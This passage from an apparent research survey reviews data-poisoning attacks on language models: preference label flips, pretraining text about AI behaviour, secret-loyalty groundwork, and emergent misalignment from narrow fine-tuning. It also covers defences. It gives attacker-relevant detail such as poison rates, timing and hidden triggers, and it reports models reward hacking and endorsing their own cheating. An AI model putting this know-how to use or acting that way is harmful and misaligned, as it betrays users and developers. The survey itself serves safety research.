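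Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, considered attackers who can only flip existing labels. They used a simplified DPO model in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical features and training adjusts only the weight of each feature. If v is the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, the gradient is −β(1 − σ(m))v with the correct label and βσ(m)v with the flipped one. Subtracting the first from the second gives

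$$\Delta g = \beta v$$

The margin has dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount at every point in training. The features are scaled so that v has a length of at most 2, which means that one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips, where g† is the gradient of the clean loss at the policy the attacker wants. In other words, g† measures how hard the clean data would push the model away from that policy.

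Because the loss adds up over all the pairs, g† normally grows with the dataset, and so does the minimum number of flips. For a goal that conflicts with the clean data, the theory therefore suggests that the poison rate matters more than the count. If the clean data have little bearing on the goal, g† can stay small however large the dataset is. This agrees with the experiments on refusals and brand mentions. However, flips alone can't introduce a trigger, and sometimes no combination of the existing pairs leads to the desired policy. The simplified model also leaves out the new features that real language models learn during training, which Seddik and Seddik's work on backdoors showed to be important.

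### Who could supply the pairs

Poisoning 0.5% of a dataset the size of Olmo 3's preference data would take 1,000 pairs, and 5% would take 10,000. A careless or malicious contractor might supply that many. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) suggests that ordinary chatbot users could also give false feedback. Rando and Tramèr warned that preference data may be even harder to check if developers automatically learn from the feedback of millions of untrusted users.

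An attacker working through user feedback would control the prompt, and so any trigger, but not the model's answers. Few individuals could produce 5% of the feedback on a popular chatbot, but a small group might well produce most of it on an obscure subject. The experiments above simulated annotators or altered public datasets, so they don't show how well a developer's sampling and filtering of user feedback would resist such an attack.

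Olmo 3's preference pairs have no human labels to flip, so an attacker would have to influence the prompts or the models that write the answers.

Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. More recently, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on a few harmless-looking preference pairs made several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

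### Defences and what they cost

Baumgärtner and colleagues propose using different sources for the SFT data and the reward model's data, so that one poisoned dataset can't corrupt both. When they had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's answers, it rarely picked those with the planted opinion in the early rounds, but it did pick them once most of the answers contained the opinion. The defence requires a second trustworthy dataset, and preference data are expensive to collect. The test was also only a simulation, because the researchers didn't train the language model on the clean reward model's choices.

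Changing the training algorithm has helped only a little. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four alternatives on Llama-2-7B. The best, IPO, reduced the average damage from 30 points to 23, but more of the damage spread to prompts without the trigger. A version of DPO designed for noisy labels gave almost no protection (28.6 points), probably because it is built to handle random mistakes, and the attacker's labels are consistently wrong whenever the trigger appears.

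A more direct approach is to limit how much harm any flipped label could do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) does this using its result about gradients. The size of the gradient shift from a flip, β‖v‖, is the same whichever answer is labelled better, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. The paper's first method removes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts before training. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

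The tests of both methods used 160,000 training pairs from Reddit, 30% of them flipped, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean data. This is zero when the two policies are identical. When the attacker had flipped the pairs with the largest shifts, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.064 with the softer method and 0.018 with outright removal. Removing pairs helped only slightly against an attacker who chose flips to reach a particular policy. It reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 when added to a version of DPO that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

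This method discards some good data. At K = 48,000, the value used in this test, the developer loses almost a third of the pairs, and the pairs with the largest shifts are those whose two answers differ most. The developer must also guess the number of flipped labels in advance. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the method discards clean pairs unnecessarily. Across three datasets, the versions with the added penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were flipped, but with fewer flips the side effects could outweigh the benefit. This matters because the triggered attacks described above needed 5% or less. The main tests used the simplified model with fixed features, and the experiments on small neural networks were only preliminary.

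Developers can instead try to see what a reward model has learned. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then examined them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, which people can often interpret. To find the features related to safety, Shi and colleagues gave each one the score

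$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ are its total activity on the preferred and rejected answers, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the features with the strongest contrasts for their relevance to safety, which left 32 out of 16,384. One of them responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human annotators exactly more than 80% of the time.

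Shi and colleagues used the activity of these 32 features to score how strongly each preference pair teaches safe behaviour. When they removed the lowest-scoring pairs, new reward models trained on the rest did better on safety tests. But an attacker could use the same ranking to find the labels that would do the most damage if flipped. When Shi and colleagues flipped a small number of these labels, safety fell sharply while ordinary chat was hardly affected.

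This inspection requires access to the reward model's internal activity and a sparse autoencoder, which here was trained on 100 million tokens of general text before any safety data. A developer who uses DPO would first have to train a reward model. The method also looks only for features that a rater recognises as related to safety, so it would probably miss a planted preference for a brand. If the preference data are already poisoned, the reward model that supplies the features is poisoned too. This may not matter much for ordinary label flips, since most pairs would still be correct. Flips tied to a trigger are harder to detect, because the reward model may treat the flipped pairs as correct whenever the trigger is present.

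## Pretraining text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text might also affect how a model behaves without anyone intending it. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that science fiction had done this to Claude. The broader hypothesis, called self-fulfilling misalignment, is that models behave worse because they were trained on text about AIs that behave badly, whether in fiction or in serious warnings.

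In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added text about AI equal to about 1% of a model's pretraining data. They used no trigger, so the experiment directly tests whether a small share of pretraining text can change the model's general disposition. Text about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that survived post-training. The effect of text about badly behaved AIs depended on when in training they added it.

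### The training data and the test

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. They trained the baseline model on ordinary text. For a second model, they used a keyword list to remove text about AI, along with unflattering text about other intelligent non-human characters. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of the rest. They trained a third model on the ordinary text plus synthetic articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and chose badly. A fourth model's training data also combined ordinary text with synthetic documents of this kind, but in these the AI chose well.

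Each set of synthetic documents came to 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. This was a small share of the training data, but about 13,000 times as much text as the 250 documents that were enough for the nonsense backdoor.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from published material on AI safety. Each scenario offered two actions, one of them misaligned. An action counted as misaligned if it would serve many possible bad goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly faithful to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario, but not the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. Tice and colleagues asked the models every question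 in four wordings and with the two options in both orders.

They also trained models on the synthetic text only late in training. Some received 500 million tokens of it during midtraining, and others received the same amount in a final stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining. All the models then went through the same post-training, which followed Olmo 3's recipe for SFT and DPO but left out reinforcement learning.

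The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The post-training figures are for a system prompt that said only that the model was an AI assistant.

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training, covered scenarios | Before, uncovered | After post-training, covered | After, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
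| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
| Bad examples in the final stage only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Good examples in the final stage only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |

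### Before post-training

Examples of good AI behavior throughout training cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% in scenarios the documents did not cover. Examples of bad behavior throughout training raised them only from 45% to 51%, with no change in scenarios the documents did not cover.

The bad examples may look weaker partly because of the test. A model that picked at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first option, because every question appeared in both orders. The baseline model favoured one position more than the others did, so its 45% may reflect guessing or position bias more than a tendency to misbehave, and 51% is about what a model with no preference would score. But guessing and position bias can't explain the 9%, or the 67% to 74% in the models trained on the bad examples late.

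Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate to 31%, which suggests that ordinary web text makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed both favourable and unfavourable text about AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gloomy predictions. On personality questions, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the baseline's. Tice and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had learned little about how an AI should behave.

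In one variation, Tice and colleagues midtrained a model on 881 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion. This reduced misaligned choices far less than the scenario documents did. Most of the text in the novels was about plot and other characters, and unlike the scenario documents, it bore little resemblance to the test. This is some reason to doubt that scattered science fiction shapes a model's behavior as strongly as text that describes what AIs do in a given situation, although the novels portrayed a good AI rather than a villain.

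### After post-training

After post-training, the model with good examples throughout still did much better than the baseline, at 12% against 41%. When the system prompt also called the assistant helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% and 34%. Post-training had made the model with good examples slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the post-training safety examples, which dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. The post-training data therefore did little to counter what the models had learned about those subjects, and more targeted data might have narrowed the gap.

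Surprisingly, the model that saw the bad examples throughout training did better than the baseline, at 27%. The models that saw them only late in training did worse, with rates about 6 to 11 percentage points above the baseline in the covered scenarios and 3 to 10 points above it in the others, depending on the system prompt.

For a poisoner, timing therefore seems to matter more than quantity. The late documents made up less than 0.1% of the text the models were trained on before post-training, yet they did lasting damage, while ten times as much text spread throughout training did not. They also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by at most one point, so those tests would not have raised suspicion. But an outsider would find it harder to get documents into midtraining data.

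These effects did not fade quickly. After post-training, Tice and colleagues trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates stayed roughly the same, and the models showed no sign of reverting to their pretrained tendencies.

### Why bad examples might make a model easier to correct

Earlier work on toxic language may explain the improvement. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Models that saw more 4chan text, up to 20% of the total, produced more toxic writing but were also easier to correct.

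The table compares models trained without 4chan text to models trained with 10% 4chan text. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic writing. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
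| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a vector of length 1 pointing in a feature's direction. If a developer shifts the model's activity by an amount α along v_i, its activity along v_j changes by α(v_i · v_j). When toxicity is highly entangled, suppressing it disturbs other things the model knows. In a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve features, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as the network saw more examples of it. On this account, a model that has read a lot of toxic text has a cleaner concept of toxicity, which later training can suppress without much collateral damage.

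Tice and colleagues suggest that something similar happened with their bad examples. The figures in the first table partly support this. Post-training lowered the rate of misaligned choices in the covered scenarios by 24 points in the model given bad examples throughout, by 4 in the baseline, and not at all in the filtered model, which was trained on the least text about AI. But it lowered the rate by similar amounts, 20 and 26 points, in the two models given bad examples late. Those two ended up worse than the model given bad examples throughout because they had started worse.

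Li's account therefore doesn't explain why 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples left the first of these models at only 51% before post-training. Its rate had fallen sharply early in midtraining, although the share of bad examples in its data had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop. They trained only one model for each condition, at about $35,000 each, so it may have been an accident of that run.

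OpenAI's replication gives the explanation some independent support. Its researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training. In chat tests, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did at least as well as a model trained without such documents. On a test of concern for human well-being, it also scored higher than the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to a model, so that it learns good behavior more easily in later training, but they did not test this hypothesis.

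### What the two-choice questions can't show

The 6.9B models were too weak to be tested as agents, so Tice and colleagues measured which options the models picked from a list, not how they acted. OpenAI found no clear effect on agentic tests. The documents had little effect on broad personality traits such as agreeableness. Their influence on darker traits, such as a willingness to manipulate people, mostly disappeared in post-training.

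Other training choices can produce a similar score. The finished 7B version of Olmo 3, trained without any of these documents, picked the misaligned option in 13.6% of the covered scenarios with the same system prompt, close to the 12.4% of the best-behaved model in the table. It had been trained on far more text and had fuller post-training. It is hard to say how much 1% of pretraining text would matter in a commercial model whose developer trains heavily against the same behaviour.

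### Installing one specific value

An attacker might want to change one value rather than a model's whole character as an AI. *Alignment midtraining for animals* used compassion for animals as a test case because ordinary safety training rarely covers it. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that favoured animal welfare, and trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A judge model scored both on 26 dilemmas involving animals. The first model scored 77% and the second 40%, although the first had trained on many more tokens.

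The model trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for people, whom those documents never mentioned, than a model trained on documents about urban density. Documents that described AI assistants as compassionate worked better than documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. One would expect this if models learn how to behave partly from descriptions of AI systems.

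But the value did not last through 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. After 2,500 examples, the document model's score had dropped to 48%, against 42% for the other model, and after 5,000 both scored about 52%. The other model's score rose even though the training had nothing to do with animals, so the test evidently measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. Even so, the document model lost most of its advantage after training on a small amount of data that didn't oppose the value.

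The effect of the good examples used by Tice and colleagues, by contrast, lasted through training on more than 2 million conversations. They used about a thousand times as much relevant text, and their models were trained on it before learning to be assistants. The animal study added its documents after instruction training, and it suggests that this order may have made the value more fragile. The animal study also doesn't show that 3,000 documents would be enough in pretraining. Its poison count was small, but its poison rate was 100% because the documents made up an entire extra training stage.

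### Changed opinions, unchanged associations

Even when a model gives the right answers about a subject, later training may not build on those answers. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes such a case. Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating on tasks can cause emergent misalignment. Earlier researchers had prevented this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same idea in advance, so that nobody would have to intervene in the later training.

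Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents, roughly 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model seemed convinced, as it defended reward hacking in debates and approved of its own cheating when asked to judge it. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating.

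The documents did not protect the model and apparently made its behaviour worse. On a combined score for harmful behaviour, the four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, while five runs without documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. Perhaps so much text about reward hacking strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and misconduct, whatever opinion the text expressed. Harmful behaviour hardly increased when the prompt during reinforcement learning said that cheating was acceptable.

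A second set of documents worked as intended. About 19,000 documents described reward-hacking models as inclined to judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model did not make. Neither these documents nor the reinforcement learning alone had much effect on the model's moral reasoning. The model trained with both justified its answers by consequences significantly more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association fairly easily but do not easily break one that pretraining has already established. They tested only one model and one training environment, and acknowledge that the distinction between new and existing associations is a simplification.

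### Pretraining text as groundwork for a later attack

The successful experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* suggests a different use for poisoned pretraining text. An attacker could use it to help give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. The text would teach the model who the person is, what they want and how a loyal agent would serve them. That knowledge doesn't make the model loyal, but a few examples in post-training might then be enough to make it act on what it knows. Those examples might also look harmless to a reviewer who didn't know about the pretraining text.

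There is good evidence that documents can determine what a model learns from later examples. *Model spec midtraining* (2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can acquire different values, depending on how earlier documents explained the behaviour in the examples. Jose and Stastny describe a case in which documents linked certain tastes in cheese to pro-American values, and training a model on the cheese preferences then brought out those values. A reviewer of the fine-tuning data would have seen only opinions about cheese. Training on documents first can also reduce the number of later examples needed. Anthropic used 41 million tokens of documents about how a model should behave, followed by 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning examples. With any number of examples, the combination reduced misaligned behaviour more than fine-tuning alone, and it achieved similar results with far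 less fine-tuning data.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, show how easily later data can undo this. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, and wrote documents that described dispatchers as either following a charter of fair rules or seeking the highest profit. Each model was midtrained on 190 million tokens of one kind of document, then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time.

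Then they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples favouring the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. The documents also had much less effect when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. In a separate model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning.

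This makes the two-stage attack less promising for two reasons. A developer whose ordinary data contradict the groundwork may remove its effect without knowing it was there. An attacker who can slip 164 explicit examples into post-training may also not need any groundwork. The attack makes most sense where explicit examples would attract attention and clean data don't cover the subject, as might be true of loyalty to an obscure company. For a famous politician or a large state, ordinary web text already supplies most of the knowledge, so additional documents might contribute little unless they created a new association.

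The closest test of an attack split across training stages covered only post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) poisoned supervised fine-tuning and preference data with the same trigger, which was meant to make models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data then reduced that rate to almost zero, so the backdoor appeared to be gone.

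Poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and then up to 1% of the preference pairs brought the backdoor's success rate close to 100% after DPO. In the smallest model, achieving this by poisoning only the preference data required a rate of 2%. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference data had no meaningful effect by itself, but it revived the backdoor in models already fine-tuned on poisoned data. A developer who tested each dataset separately would have underestimated the danger.

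Both stages of that attack taught the same harmful response, so it doesn't show that innocent-looking descriptions could replace the first stage. The experiments with descriptive documents used tens or hundreds of millions of tokens in a dedicated stage shortly before the later training. They didn't test whether a few hundred documents scattered through trillions of tokens would have the same effect. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to pretrain matched models with and without a small share of descriptive text, then compare how many poisoned post-training examples each model needs before it acquires the loyalty.

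## Narrow training data that changes a model's persona

Text describing AI systems can change a model's persona, but so can a few thousand fine-tuning examples that never mention AI or values. Researchers have produced such changes with faulty code, bad health advice and lists of old bird names. The amount of data needed depends heavily on what else is in the training set and which questions the testers ask.

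### Faulty code and harmful answers

Betley and colleagues (February 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. After this training, the model gave harmful answers to many questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

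Their main test asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and a second model judged the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, reports that 20% of answers were misaligned, or 65% when the wording of the questions resembled that of a coding task.

Two control datasets helped to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second control contained the same code as the original dataset, learning to write flawed code can't have been enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model also learned what the examples implied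 about the assistant. An assistant seems malicious if it slips security flaws into a customer's program without being asked, but not if it writes the same code for a teacher who requested it.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI with 6,000 examples of wrong advice in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a reviewer checking for poisoned data is less likely to notice subtle errors. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

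Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written example, so they took the result as a sign that the broader misbehaviour was easy for the model to find, perhaps because pretraining had already taught it. The retrained model sometimes referred to itself in its written reasoning as a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

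Rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different questions and grading standards. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter grader, which counted answers as misaligned if they were malicious, illegal or unethical, but not if they only expressed, for example, a wish for more power. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes replacing the single rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, measured on 3,202 test items. It also proposes distinguishing real changes in behaviour from a loss of ability.

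### What share of the data has to be bad

In the original experiment, every training example was bad. A poisoner would usually control only some of a model's training examples, so Wang and colleagues tested mixtures. They kept each training set at 6,000 examples and combined insecure code with secure code, or subtly wrong health advice with correct advice. With health advice, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad. With code, it didn't appear until 75% were bad, and it was still mild.

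These shares are much larger than the 0.5% to 5% of preference data that planted triggered behaviours in earlier experiments. One would expect this difference if the result depends on how much of the other data contradicts the poison. Here, all the clean examples came from the same field as the bad ones and showed an assistant doing the same job properly. Wang and colleagues warn that their figures are not a lower bound, because other researchers have changed models with much smaller shares.

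The mixing experiment also can't show whether the rate or the number of bad examples matters, because the training sets were all the same size. In a dataset as large as Olmo 3's 2.3 million fine-tuning examples, it would take 575,000 bad examples if the 25% rate is what matters, but only 1,500, or less than 0.1% of the data, if the number is. The effect also depends on which bad examples are used. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing one fifth of them lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points, while removing a different fifth raised it by 10.

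### A feature that resembles a character

Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to see what the fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues later used the same kind of tool on reward models. The GPT-4o autoencoder covered a single layer and had 2.1 million features, each corresponding to a direction in the space of the layer's possible activations.

They ran the 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and measured how much the average activity of each feature had risen, which gave them 1,000 candidates. A feature might become more active without affecting the answers, so they also tested each candidate by steering. They added a multiple of the feature's direction to the original model's activity and checked whether the model began to misbehave, then subtracted the direction from the misaligned models' activity and checked whether they improved.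 They limited the strength of the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features had the strongest effects in these tests.

To find out what these features represented, the researchers looked for the texts that activated them most. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

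This suggests how narrow data could have a broad effect. A model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and some of them are malicious. Training the model to give bad car advice can make a malicious character more active, since that is one way to raise the probability of the bad answers. The same character also has views on politics, crime and marriage, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

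The toxic persona feature was noticeably more active after fine-tuning with only 5% bad examples (300 out of 6,000), although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive in other ways. A small amount of poisoned data may therefore move a model towards a different persona before its answers to ordinary test questions change. But the feature's activity alone doesn't show that a model trained on 5% bad data would ever harm a user. The researchers also knew which misbehaviour they were looking for.

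### How quickly good data reverses it

A small amount of good data largely undid the change. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, correct health advice, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model retrained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The unrelated data seems to have done more to restore the assistant's general character than to stop it writing insecure code.

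Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found the same on smaller open models. They made training sets for twelve combinations of a subject (medicine, finance or sport) and a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), each with good and bad versions of the answers. After training a model on bad answers for one combination, they could bring its misalignment close to zero by training it on good answers from almost any of the twelve.

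That is reassuring for a developer whose later training data is clean, but the relearning experiments by Huang, Chen and Dong suggest that the recovery can be fragile.

### Does the whole persona change?

Some researchers think that talk of personas makes the effect seem more general than it is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They collected 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each one, they measured how far the original model's internal activity on the question was from its average activity on the bad training prompts, using

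$$d = 1 - \cos(x, \mu)$$

where x is the activity on the question, μ is the average for the training prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were.

The fine-tuned models tended to give less harmful answers to questions that were further from the training data. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, and was close to zero for the same models before fine-tuning. A developer could therefore roughly predict, before training, which questions a set of bad examples would affect most. The correlation describes averages over groups of up to 20 questions, measured at whichever layer gave the best result, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate.

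Li, Dai and colleagues also rewrote training sets in a different format while keeping the content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code that returned the same advice. This cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. In another experiment, they identified the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. If both datasets had activated the same evil character, removing the insecure-code model's direction should also have lowered the rate.

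Their last comparison is less convincing. They told unmodified models to act evil and found that, on average, the harmfulness of the answers was unrelated to the distance from the training data. But that average, −0.08, comes from four models with very different results, including −0.66 for an Olmo model and +0.69 for a Gemma model. A persona could also be more active in some situations than in others. The evidence counts against a single switch that makes a model evil everywhere, but not against the weaker idea that many dispositions shift together.

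Askin and colleagues add that the task matters more than the subject in determining where bad behavior spreads. A model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but much less likely to write misleading summaries of medical texts. Training on either advice or tutoring strongly affected the other, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. They also connected this spread to pretraining, using a small model trained from scratch on an artificial language. Each task in that language had two valid kinds of answer, one of which they arbitrarily called misaligned. When they raised the share of these answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, the effects of later narrow training on the hardest task spread about twice as far to other subjects (15% instead of 7%). Raising the share made little difference on the easiest task. The "misaligned" answers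 weren't actually harmful, so this is only a hint that poisoned pretraining data could make a later attack spread further.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the spread of a persona often follows a regular curve. If p_in is the share of answers that show the persona on prompts like the training data, and p_out is the share on other prompts, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

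Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and a and b depend on the model and the training. If a is −2 and b is 1, then when 50% of the answers close to the training data show the persona, only 2.3% of other answers do. When the share close to the training data reaches 97.7%, the share among other answers reaches 50%. A model can therefore change a lot in one area while tests in other areas detect almost nothing.

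### Clean data can hide the change

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether mixing in good data removes emergent misalignment or only confines it to certain prompts. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in shares from 5% to 90%, then asked the models the usual eight questions. They asked each question both normally and with an instruction to format the answer like Python code, which resembled the bad training examples. They also trained some models first on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations.

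| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
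| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | GPT-4o | About 0.04% | 0.41% |

The mixed models appeared almost perfectly safe on the normal questions, even when 90% of their training data was bad. When tested with the code format, they gave the same kinds of harmful answers as before, on subjects unrelated to programming. Some misalignment appeared in this format even when only 5% of the data was insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It works like a backdoor, but nobody has to design it, because the model learns the trigger from whatever distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones.

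So the thresholds of 25% and 75% apply to misbehaviour on ordinary questions. On questions that resemble the bad data, GPT-4o was nearly as misaligned with 20% insecure code as with 90%, so reducing the share of bad data gave little protection until that share was quite low. The type of clean data probably matters as well. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code and saw mild misalignment when 75% of the data was insecure, while diluting it with ordinary conversations kept misalignment below 0.4% when 90% was insecure. Conversations train the model directly on how to behave in a chat, but they don't contradict what it has learned about code.

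Training on good data after the bad data worked much better than mixing the two. The remaining misalignment rate of 0.41% is ten times the rate on normal questions. But the test used only eight questions, with 100 answers to each from each of three training runs, so this rate amounts to about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, compared with about one for the normal questions. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, so the remaining misalignment is probably real, but it is weak evidence that corrective training leaves a serious problem behind.

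In another experiment, the good and bad data were nearly identical in form. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. With 20% bad recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to three of the ordinary questions. When the researchers reworded these questions to mention the sea or seafood, it gave misaligned answers 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time. This model also did as well as the original on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, where models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse. GPT-4.1, however, gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions even with 10% bad recipes.

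The original educational control, in which users requested insecure code for legitimate purposes, also had a hidden effect. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data still gave almost no misaligned answers to normal questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar educational explanation. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

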